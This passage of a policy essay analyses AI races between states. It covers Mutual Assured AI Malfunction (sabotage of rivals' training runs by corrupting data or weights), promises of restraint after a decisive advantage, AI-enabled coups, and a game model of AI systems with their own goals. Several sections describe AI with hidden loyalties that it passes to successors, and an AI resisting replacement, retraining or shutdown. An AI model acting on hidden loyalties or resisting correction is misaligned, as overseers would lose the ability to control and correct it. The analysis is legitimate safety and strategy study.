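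In both cases a stronger state declined to attack a weaker one that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. A follower in an AI race between nuclear powers would be attacking a stronger state that could retaliate with them, so the record gives some reason to doubt that it would attack. But neither the Soviet nor the Chinese bomb threatened the United States' existence as an independent country, whereas a DSA might threaten the follower's. States have also fought when they feared being overtaken. In 1914, for example, the head of the German army wanted a war before Russia had finished rearming.

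### Size, cost and uncertainty

In 2014, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examined when an expected shift in power leads to war. They considered the size of the shift, the losses a war would cause and uncertainty about the rival's programme. A simple example with made-up payoffs shows how these factors can interact.

Suppose a follower would lose 10 if its rival completed a secret project, and could certainly stop the project by attacking, but would lose 3 by doing so. If it stood to lose less than 3 from the project, it would never attack. But when it would lose 10, it should attack whenever it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the project exists. A follower that attacked on a well-founded suspicion of just over 30 per cent would be attacking over a project that did not exist in almost seven cases out of ten. The United States made this kind of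 mistake in 2003, when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

The leader can foresee the attack. Suppose it gains G if the project succeeds and loses L if the follower discovers and destroys it. The follower deters the project if its chance of doing so is greater than

G / (G + L)

To deter the leader when G is 10 and L is 5, the follower must be able to stop two thirds of such projects. If it can, the leader never starts one and there is no war, even though the shift in power would have been large. War is more likely when a project would matter a great deal but is hard to detect, because the leader may risk starting it and the follower may attack on suspicion.

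A DSA makes deterrence harder by raising G, the value of the prize. If G is 100 and the penalty is still 5, the follower must be able to stop more than 95 per cent of attempts to deter the leader. The follower could instead threaten a heavier penalty, but a threat to do more damage is also more likely to start a wider war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a threat of this sort could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it is finished.

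One argument is that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control what it builds. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project without first settling how hard AI is to control.

Rivals could escalate gradually, starting with espionage, such as breaking into the phones and workplace messages of an AI company's staff. They could then turn to covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt the training data, alter the model's weights or make its chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, so the victim might blame ordinary faults. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm meant to damage Iran's uranium enrichment programme.

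If covert methods weren't enough, the rival could openly delete code or launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. It could then escalate to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on many data centres at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

The leader would struggle to protect itself. No defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals could also sabotage it during the extra years of construction. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, even without a treaty.

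To keep the arrangement stable, each side would have to make clear how it would escalate, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. States would also put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that could have undermined deterrence. They would let rivals inspect their facilities, so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only running consumer services.

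MAIM is closer to Russell's actual proposal than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest when they cite him as proposing preventive nuclear strikes. In both, a state threatens force unless its rival accepts limits, and hopes the threat will be enough. Under MAIM, however, the force can begin with corrupting a file instead of dropping an atomic bomb, and both sides can make the threat.

### Seeing the project and drawing the line

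Deterrence works only if rivals can recognise a dangerous project in time. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements. A 1980s treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but no comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do.

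Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to provide much of this information. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a facility on site and report only whether it was keeping to the agreed limits, without revealing secrets. They call this idea speculative. Each side would also need a reason to trust the inspecting AI.

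Even with a perfect view of the project, rivals couldn't tell whether it had crossed a line. Hendrycks and colleagues explain how a state might escalate but are much vaguer about what would provoke a state to do so. They say that a state can expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, so the most nervous rival sets the limit for everyone. If five rivals each have an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching that judgement in a given year, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will.

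A project might also provoke its rivals without achieving much. In one scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, an American project escapes sabotage and remains under control but fails to produce superintelligence. China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. Agreed limits, such as a cap on the size of a training run, might help, but they would need frequent revision because more efficient methods let developers do more with the same hardware.

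Secrecy makes sabotage safer for the attacker but weakens it as a warning. A state that blames its failed training run on a software fault will try again, because it doesn't know that anyone has punished it. The attacker can still delay the project as long as its sabotage keeps working.

### Would sabotage keep working?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could hold back AI permanently. Better algorithms and chips would continue to appear, and developers are learning to spread training across several sites, so they might eventually not need the huge data centres that make convenient targets. Destroying a data centre also wouldn't destroy a finished model if copies of its files existed elsewhere.

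Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this limit. They don't expect the standoff to last decades, and they think states would use the time to agree on inspections. The value of their proposal therefore depends on how much time it gains and what states do with it.

A rival might not gain much by attacking if the leader's defences improve quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a leading project could use its own AI to find and fix security flaws, and that better surveillance could expose disloyal staff. They add that even the countries best at cyberwarfare have rarely used it to do severe, targeted damage, including during wars. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prepare better cyberattacks against such projects, but the leader would be improving its defences at the same time.

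They also want AI companies to protect their models from terrorists and other thieves. Much of that security would also keep out a rival's saboteurs. A state that followed all their advice might therefore weaken MAIM without meaning to, and its rivals couldn't easily tell whether it was worried about terrorists or preparing to dominate other states.

The leader can also keep trying. If each attempt has only a 20 per cent chance of escaping sabotage, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 67 per cent. To discourage the next attempt, sabotage has to do the leader more harm than spoiling a training run.

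### From cyberattack to nuclear war

If cyberattacks and insider sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this dangerously unstable. A state might misjudge where its rival was training its best model and strike the wrong data centre, and the rival might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A follower would need to be much surer of its fears before launching missiles than before tampering with a training run. Suppose it rates nuclear war as a loss of 100 and domination by the leader as a loss of 60. The other figures below are also made up:

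| Form of attack | Chance that it stops the project | Chance that it leads to nuclear war | How likely domination must be for the attack to make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 0.1% | About 0.6% |
| Open cyberattack | 50% | 2% | About 7% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 30% | About 58% |

On these figures, a follower would covertly sabotage projects on the slightest suspicion, including many that were harmless. It would launch missiles only if it thought domination more likely than not. A promise of restraint from the leader might therefore prevent a missile strike but do little to prevent sabotage.

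A follower that expects its own nuclear arsenal to become useless has a strong reason to attack, but the leader can still retaliate with nuclear weapons today. A missile strike makes sense only if the follower fears the leader's future weapons more than the ones the leader has now.

Sabotage could make a crisis harder to manage even without a missile strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. The state would then overestimate its own strength, and both sides might go to war expecting to win.

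This doesn't necessarily make MAIM worse than an unrestrained race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that such a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which would raise it more. They are also unsure how MAIM would affect AI safety. A long standoff would give researchers more time to learn to control AI, but it might also encourage governments to build systems designed to seek power over an enemy.

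### How likely is a preventive war?

Zachary Burdette and colleagues, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025, thought AI was unlikely to cause a major war. Rendall and colleagues are more worried, though they offer several reasons to doubt that rivals would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it doesn't exist yet and they have no experience of it. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop it from doing something that looks harmless.

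This disbelief makes war less likely, but it also undermines MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the threat of attack can restrain a state only if its leaders expect rivals to take superintelligence seriously enough to carry it out. A government that sees its AI programme as ordinary industrial policy won't expect anyone to bomb it. If its rival's leaders have meanwhile become convinced of the danger, they could attack before the government learns that they have changed their minds.

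Rendall and colleagues think that leaders could change their minds quickly if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a DSA. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war, even if neither government had planned a preventive attack.

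Evidence about China's intentions is somewhat reassuring. Rendall and colleagues say China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and a government that isn't expecting a race to the finish has less reason to attack the leader. They conclude that it is very hard to predict how superintelligence would affect international relations. Two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers' agreement about the dangers of a race isn't independent confirmation.

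For now, a deliberate war to stop an AI project seems unlikely, while espionage and covert sabotage seem much more plausible. War would become more likely if rival governments came to believe the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage just as espionage and sabotage stopped working. The same AI progress might cause both changes, by convincing rivals of the threat and improving the leader's defences.

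### Does the threat restore cooperation?

The threat of sabotage can restore cooperation because rivals can punish an actor that is still trying to get a DSA, even though they can't punish one that already has it. In the earlier example of two countries that had agreed to hold back, cooperation failed once cheating had about a 20 per cent chance of bringing permanent dominance. Suppose that chance would be 60 per cent without sabotage. If rivals could stop three quarters of attempts, it would fall to 15 per cent and the agreement would hold, but if they could stop only half, it would be 30 per cent and the agreement would fail.

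Mutual deterrence lasts only while both sides remain vulnerable, and each has a reason to make itself less vulnerable. In the nuclear case, a state could protect its deterrent by hiding more submarines. But under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the follower's ability to punish the leader depends on weaknesses in the leader's data centres and software. The leader controls these systems and will want to fix the weaknesses.

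The threat of sabotage is therefore most useful for enforcing an agreement that both sides already want. Inspectors could look for violations, and sabotage would be the penalty if they found one. Without an agreement, rivals would probably make frequent covert attacks on projects they only half understood. These attacks might slow AI development, but they would mean that cooperation had already failed.

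## Could a leader credibly promise not to use its advantage?

The leader in an AI race could try to remove its rivals' reason for sabotage or attack by promising not to threaten their survival, even if it becomes able to. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. The promise is narrow, since the United States could keep building the most powerful AI it can and compete hard in every other way, as long as its rivals remained independent states.

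Some Americans might object to reassuring an adversary at all. Patell and Guest reply that reassurance is meant to spare the United States a very damaging war, even one it would probably win. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

### Why rivals might doubt the promise

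Patell and Guest think a DSA makes the commitment problem worse in two ways.

The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to deter a country today may look trivial once it has a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the United States put up a bond worth a tenth of its economy. Losing it would be very painful now, but if AI made the economy ten times larger, the bond would be worth only 1 per cent of it, and the gains from breaking the promise would have grown enormously.

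The type shift problem is that the leader's aims may change before it gains a DSA. An election could bring in a more aggressive government, or the same officials could become more ambitious as more became possible. Nobody has ever governed with that much power, so a politician's record is a poor guide to how they would use it, and rivals may assume that it would corrupt them.

### The promise as a game

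Patell and Guest adapt models by Fearon and Powell into a game with three steps:

1. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It chooses a signal of restraint, such as a promise with a penalty m for breaking it.
2. The rival sees the signal but not the leader's true aims, and either attacks or waits. A war costs each side c.
3. If the rival waits, the leader gets a DSA and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it costs the rival V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive leader gains V_D and a restrained one gains nothing. If the leader leaves the DSA unused, both sides get 0.

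A leader could attach a penalty, m, to its promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). This is an example of tying hands, in which the leader incurs the penalty only if it breaks its word. An aggressive leader keeps the promise if m is at least V_D, its gain from breaking the promise. Suppose V_D is 60. With a penalty of 50, the leader would make the promise, wait until it had the DSA, and then break the promise for a net gain of 10.

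A leader would make this promise whatever its intentions, because it wants to avoid a war either way. The rival therefore learns nothing about those intentions from the promise and is reassured only by the size of the penalty for breaking it.

Sunk costs can't make the promise credible. A country pays these costs, such as the expense of mobilising troops, whatever it does later. In an ordinary crisis they can show resolve, because a country that wasn't prepared to fight wouldn't pay them. But in this game a restrained leader would pay at most 20 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the war and then dominate. If the sunk cost were 30, only the aggressive leader would pay it. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail for the same reason, since the leader owes them whether or not it keeps its word.

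A more promising option is a reducible cost. The leader puts down a deposit and gets it back only if it doesn't use its advantage. The deposit must still be worth at least V_D, but nobody has to be strong enough to collect a fine from a country with a DSA.

To represent the type shift problem, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained leader turns aggressive with probability p before the DSA arrives. Waiting then costs the rival pV_B on average, while war costs c, so the rival waits only if

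p ≤ c / V_B

With c = 20 and V_B = 100, the limit is 20 per cent. If the DSA is five years away and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that an aggressive government takes over and stays in power, p is about 23 per cent, so the rival attacks even though it believes the present government is sincere.

This limit matters only if the penalty is too small to deter the later leader. A penalty of at least V_D would deter an aggressive government no matter when it became aggressive. But nobody knows how much a future government will value domination. For example, a penalty of 60 deters a leader that values domination at 60, but not a successor that values it at 200.

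The formula also assumes that a preventive attack always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time and, apart from losses from the war itself, failure left the rival no worse off than waiting, the limit would rise to 40 per cent. A more destructive war would also raise the limit. Real rivals may therefore tolerate considerably more than 20 per cent doubt.

### Voters, allies and Congress

The usual penalty for breaking a public promise is a loss of reputation. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments would want to, but might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest think some of the penalty would survive, because prospering peacefully may be more attractive than ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough by itself to make a promise credible.

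Congress could make a sudden attack harder by requiring presidents to consult it first, but presidents have often found ways around such rules. In 2011 the American government argued that its air strikes in Libya didn't count as "hostilities", and so weren't subject to the usual 60-day limit on fighting without congressional approval. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That requirement might not cover an attack by AI-controlled weapons, which could end within an afternoon and involve no soldiers.

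Better-drafted laws might restrain one aggressive president. They would do much less if Congress and the public had also come to favour domination.

### Restraint built into AI

A stronger kind of promise would take away the leader's ability to break it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee.

A leader could try to make its promise credible by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. If every American AI reliably refused to help end another country's independence, the US government couldn't use AI for that purpose.

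Developers can't yet make AI that reliable. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. A rival would need to check that the clause worked, that nobody had since removed it, and that the United States had no unrestricted AI in a secret data centre. The last check would be especially hard, and might require the United States to let foreigners track much of its computing power.

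Even an AI that never broke the rule could help the armed forces indirectly. It might invent a better battery or a cheaper sensor for peaceful reasons, which they could then use in a weapon. Forbidding all such research would sacrifice much of AI's value.

The AI could also help build a successor without the clause. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to work on any successor that lacks it. The refusal would have to last through many generations of AI. It would also mean deliberately building systems that resist changes to their goals, so developers might be unable to correct a mistake in those goals.

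A sovereignty clause could still be useful as a modest signal, particularly if the government had to follow a public procedure to remove it. The procedure would delay the removal and might give rivals some warning.

The same limits could also be built into hardware. Researchers have proposed chips with mechanisms (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) that could prevent an AI from having certain dangerous capabilities, even if its operator wanted it to have them. In 2025 the designers thought the technology might still take several years to develop. It would also face the problem of peaceful inventions, and rivals would have to be sure that the leader had no large stock of chips without these mechanisms.

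### Weapons that can only defend

Active shields are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, an idea Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. A shield might fire only after detecting an attack, so its owner couldn't use it to strike first.

Rivals would have to be confident that a shield's limits were real and that its owner couldn't remove them. Shields would also have to make up most of the owner's arsenal, or the owner could attack with its other weapons. And they would have to be very hard to fool. The owner might feed a shield false evidence of an attack to unlock it, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. When negotiating what should count as an attack, each side would have a reason to favour a test that it secretly knew how to cheat.

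A simpler limit would depend only on the weapon's location. Patell and Guest give the example of an American Minuteman III missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. The missile would only have to detect its own position and wouldn't have to determine who started the war. But it couldn't retaliate against the adversary either, so a country that limited its whole arsenal this way would give up its own deterrent.

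Even imperfect shields would give a rival less to fear from waiting if they made a defence likely to succeed and a first strike likely to fail. Existing nuclear weapons have locks that stop individuals from launching them without authorisation, which suggests that restrictions on weapons are practical. However, these locks don't stop the government that owns the weapons from using them.

### Deposits and automatic penalties

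In an escrow arrangement, the United States would give a third party something valuable, which it would lose if it broke its promise. If the deposit were returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using computer chips, which the United States could keep in a country it doesn't control and use remotely for as long as it liked. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

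The deposit would have to be worth at least as much to an aggressive leader as world domination, and no government is likely to part with that much. Chips also go out of date, so the United States would have to keep adding new ones. Patell and Guest mention historical treasures as something AI couldn't make more plentiful, but a government set on ruling the world might be willing to lose them.

The leader might also steal the deposit back with the same weapons it used to attack its rival. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack. The leader would then have to defeat its rival and capture the chips at the same moment, which is harder than doing either alone.

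Automatic degradation would remove the need for a host. If the leader struck first, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of its own assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly similar provision. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

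If the leader's data centres were designed to switch off on evidence that it had struck first, an enemy could try to forge that evidence just before attacking. A manual override would protect against this, but an aggressive leader could also use it to keep the data centres running after its own first strike. The leader could also build new AI without the shutdown mechanism, just as it could build new AI without sovereignty clauses.

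Patell and Guest hope that several measures together might convince rivals even if no single measure would. How much this helps depends on whether the measures fail for different reasons. If a government adopts sovereignty clauses, hardware limits, active shields and automatic degradation, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6 per cent. But one secret programme of unrestricted AI and weapons could get around all four. If there is a 30 per cent chance that such a programme exists, the risk that they all fail is at least 30 per cent, however many more safeguards of this kind the government adds. Escrow doesn't have this weakness, because the leader loses its deposit whichever weapons it uses.

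Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the more drastic measures today, and they don't claim that it should. They also think that being too good at making binding promises could be dangerous, because adversaries could use threats to extract promises that go well beyond respecting the adversaries' own sovereignty.

### Have dominant countries restrained themselves before?

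History gives some reason for more optimism. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks what the winners of major wars do with their sudden power. They can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that limit everyone, including themselves. No country had emerged from such a war as dominant as the United States in 1945, and none had done so much to build institutions. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods economic institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan.

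Ikenberry argues that these institutions reassured weaker countries because they could "limit the returns to power". He compares them to a constitution, under which a party that loses an election can accept the result because its losses are limited and it may win next time. After 1945, American allies could also follow open political debates in the United States and had regular ways to influence its decisions.

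Patell and Guest expect a promise to become less believable as the leader grows stronger. Ikenberry thinks a wide gap in power makes a bargain easier, because the leader has more to offer and weaker states have more to fear without one. Both could be right, but for power gaps of different sizes. A country that is very strong but expects to decline may accept limits now in return for rules that will protect it later. A country with a DSA doesn't expect to decline, so it needs that protection much less.

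The treatment of West Germany and Japan is probably the best evidence that a country can hold back when the other side is helpless. The United States and its allies had defeated and occupied both countries. *Crisis of the Old Order* recounts how they became American partners and eventually the world's second- and third-largest economies. But the United States wanted strong partners against the Soviet Union, and a country with a DSA wouldn't need partners against anyone.

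Soviet leaders at the end of the Cold War were in a position closer to that of a follower in an AI race. They let a united Germany join NATO, although this shifted power sharply against them. Ikenberry thinks they gave way partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit their weakness. But they also still had a huge nuclear arsenal, so we can't tell from this case whether reassurance would have been enough without deterrence.

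After the Soviet collapse, the United States was the only great power, a situation that political scientists call unipolarity. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. He reasoned that no rival would start a contest it could not hope to win, and that the United States had the means and the motive to calm disputes among other states. If Wohlforth was right, a large enough lead can keep the peace without elaborate promises.

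Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), notes that the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. All four wars, over Kuwait and Kosovo and in Afghanistan and Iraq, were against opponents without nuclear weapons. He considers every other nuclear power, even North Korea, able to deter the United States. The pattern is consistent with fear of retaliation explaining much of American restraint, though four wars are too few to prove it. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because the United States did not attack most countries without nuclear weapons.

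Neither period involved a DSA. In the late 1940s the Soviet army was the strongest force on the Eurasian landmass, and after 1989 several countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Monteiro says that his theory would no longer apply to a country that could control how all the others behaved abroad. The historical record is therefore evidence that very powerful countries can show restraint, but it provides little evidence about whether a country that no other could punish would do the same.

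Ikenberry's account also gives less reason to trust a promise from China. He finds that democracies can bind themselves more convincingly than other states, and that the institutions that worked best after 1945 joined democracies to one another. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research group, goes further, claiming that American law would make the United States obey an AI treaty more or less faithfully, while China would intend to cheat. This is an opinion about Chinese motives, but American leaders who share it won't accept a Chinese promise of restraint as a fair exchange for their own.

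### Why a weak promise might be enough

The game assumes that the leader will certainly get a DSA, but real rivals may doubt that one is even possible. Let q be the chance that the leader gets one. The rival now waits if qp is no more than c/V_B, where p is the chance that the leader would use it. With the same costs as before:

| Chance that the leader gets a DSA | Highest tolerable chance that it would use it |
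|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | 100% |

A rival that thinks the leader has only a one-in-five chance of gaining a DSA needs no reassurance. If it thinks the chance is even, it only needs to believe that the leader would probably not use the advantage. This is why Patell and Guest think ordinary measures, such as diplomacy and tighter oversight of the armed forces, could make a real difference, even though they would fail to reassure a rival that was certain the leader would gain a DSA.

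Reassurance is also easier if the rival expects the DSA to be temporary. If the rival thinks it will eventually catch up, V_B might be 40 instead of 100, and it would tolerate a 50 per cent chance of aggression even if a DSA were certain. The promise would have to last only until the rival caught up.

The doubt that makes a weak promise sufficient could disappear quickly. A rival that puts p at 30 per cent will wait until q passes two thirds, so a dramatic advance in AI could start a war even if the rival's opinion of the leader had not changed.

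Making a promise can also weaken that doubt. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that such weapons are on the way. Suppose a new rule lowers p from 40 to 30 per cent but raises q from 40 to 70 per cent. The combined risk rises from 16 to 21 per cent, and the rival attacks because of a measure meant to calm it. General commitments, such as a broad policy against first strikes, would probably reveal less.

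### Restraint as a wider policy

In *AI and Grand Strategy* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen recommend a different kind of restraint. They want the United States to have fewer military commitments abroad and to concentrate on trade, diplomacy and its own economy, but they don't propose a promise about a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it were large enough to threaten the American homeland, and that nuclear deterrence keeps the homeland secure.

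A government that accepted this argument would have little reason to attack a rival that was ahead, whatever the rival had promised. It might also look less threatening when it was ahead itself. But Lonergan and Jensen say that American policy has partly gone against this argument, with overseas raids and threats to seize land in the first year of President Trump's second term. A reputation for restraint makes promises more believable, so such behaviour could make a later promise about AI harder to believe.

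Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from February 2026, comes closer to Patell and Guest. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Under his plan, the follower makes a promise as well as the leader. He offers it as an alternative to the mutual threats of sabotage in MAIM.

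Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, the power shift problem becomes much easier to solve. An aggressive leader that could gain 60 all at once needs a penalty of 60 to deter it. If the same gain came in six steps of 10, a penalty of 10 at each step would be enough, as long as rivals could still impose it. The last steps would be the hardest to police, because by then the leader might have little left to fear from its rivals.

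When he wrote, Mazarr saw no sign that either government expected a sudden, decisive moment. He accepts that this could change if a clear threshold appeared. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and would combine them with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and above all a society able to withstand attacks.

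## Does the argument hold for companies, factions and AI systems?

A government's promise of restraint can reassure its rivals only while that government controls its country's AI. A company, a group of officers or the AI itself might take control instead, and the threats that restrain states might not restrain them. A company has to worry about its own country's courts and police, while plotters inside a government have to worry that other officials will refuse to help. An AI system with its own goals has a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained.

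### Seizing a state from inside

Rulers have always needed other people's help. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to control the streets, police to arrest opponents and officials to run the ministries, and any of them may refuse. The limits on a government's power therefore work partly like the fishing agreement, in that leaders respect them because they expect too many people to stop cooperating if they don't.

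Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that AI could make much of this help unnecessary. They are especially concerned about three developments.

An AI workforce loyal to a single person could help that person seize power. A soldier told to fire on a crowd may refuse, and an official told to falsify election results may call a journalist. An AI system trained to obey the head of state would do neither, unless its developers had also trained it to refuse illegal orders. The head of state wouldn't have to replace the whole army with AI systems, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

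Loyalties can also be hidden. Someone who helps to build an AI system could train it to serve them while it appeared to serve its owner. The armed forces might test the system, find nothing wrong and deploy it widely. If it then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Generals and legislators wouldn't know to object, as they could if the system openly answered to one person.

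The third danger is exclusive access. A few plotters in a company or government might have AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. Normally the courts, the press and the opposition can find advisers about as able as the plotters', but they would struggle against thousands of copies of a system they weren't allowed to use.

All three reduce the number of people who have to take part, which also makes a plot easier to hide. If each participant has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about one chance in 23,000 of staying secret, while one that needs 20 has an 82 per cent chance.

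Seizing a state is much easier than gaining a DSA. The plotters only need to be stronger than the rest of their own country, perhaps for a few days, and the new rulers would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. A coup could therefore happen in a world where no country could dominate the others, and it wouldn't by itself end cooperation between states. But the risk of a coup would make promises of restraint harder to believe, because a coup is another way for an aggressive government to replace a restrained one before the DSA arrives, and voters couldn't reverse it at the next election.

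The AI itself would also be a risk to the plotters. If they replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems that then stopped obeying, they would have few people left to help them. Systems they believed were secretly loyal to them might also turn out to be loyal to someone else.

### What a company has to fear

Unlike states, companies have a higher authority that can enforce their agreements. Suppose several AI companies agree to slow down and one of them is far ahead. The others may be unable to punish it for cheating, but their government can fine it, arrest its executives or cut off the electricity to its data centres. A company's lead over its competitors therefore doesn't rule out cooperation unless the company can also escape its government's control.

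That would be hard because the company's staff and most of its equipment are in places the police can reach, and it has no nuclear weapons to deter them. Its own government can send inspectors with a warrant, whereas foreign rivals trying to stop its project may have to use sabotage or missiles.

This protection depends on the government being willing and able to act. A government that thinks it is in a race with a foreign power may not want to slow down its leading company. It may also rely on that company's AI for its cyber defences, or for the intelligence that would have warned it of a plot. If the head of state and the head of the company are plotting together, each removes the main check on the other.

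OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a current example of unequal access. OpenAI classified it as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety framework. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests.

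This falls far short of a DSA, because it concerns one kind of capability and OpenAI remains subject to American law. There are also good reasons for the restriction, which keeps dangerous tools from criminals and can give defenders time to prepare. But the more dangerous a capability is, the stronger the case for restricting it, and the greater the advantage of the few who can still use it. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share such capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no single group has exclusive access. Each additional body would make a coup harder but would also give thieves another place to steal the model from.

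### Humans and AI systems as opponents

Companies and factions are made up of people, whom other people can arrest. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a conflict in which one side is AI. The systems they have in mind have goals that conflict with people's, can plan around how people will respond, and are moderately powerful. A weaker system would be easy to control, while a much stronger one could reliably defeat humanity, which would amount to a DSA.

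Such a conflict could begin with an ordinary business decision. Under present law an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system can't pursue its goals after being replaced, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and perhaps the armed forces will side with the owner, which gives the system a reason to disable them too.

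Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so it includes people switching a system off or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

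This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side is peaceful, attacking raises a player's payoff from 3,000 to 5,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back raises it from 0 to 1,000. Both therefore attack, although both would be better off at peace. The result depends on assuming that attacking is better than being attacked, and that the winner's gains outweigh the cost of fighting.

The threat of legal penalties doesn't deter the AI, because it already expects people to switch it off if they can, and they have nothing worse to threaten it with. An actor can therefore be impossible to deter because it has nothing to lose, even if it isn't strong enough to dominate anyone.

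People would be tempted to withdraw a promise not to switch AI systems off, because keeping it would make them worse off by roughly as much as it benefits the AI. A contract not to attack would be no more reliable, because if either side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it or nobody left to sue. The leader in Patell and Guest's argument has the same difficulty in promising not to use a DSA.

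### Peace through small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. These rights, which corporations already have, would let people and AI systems make ordinary bargains, each small enough for a court to enforce. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked.

Even a small bargain can be a prisoner's dilemma if nobody enforces it, because the buyer would like to keep both the goods and the money. A court changes this by making the cheat pay:

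| Result of one trade | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides perform | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one side performs | 0 for that side, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| Neither side performs | 1 each | 1 each |

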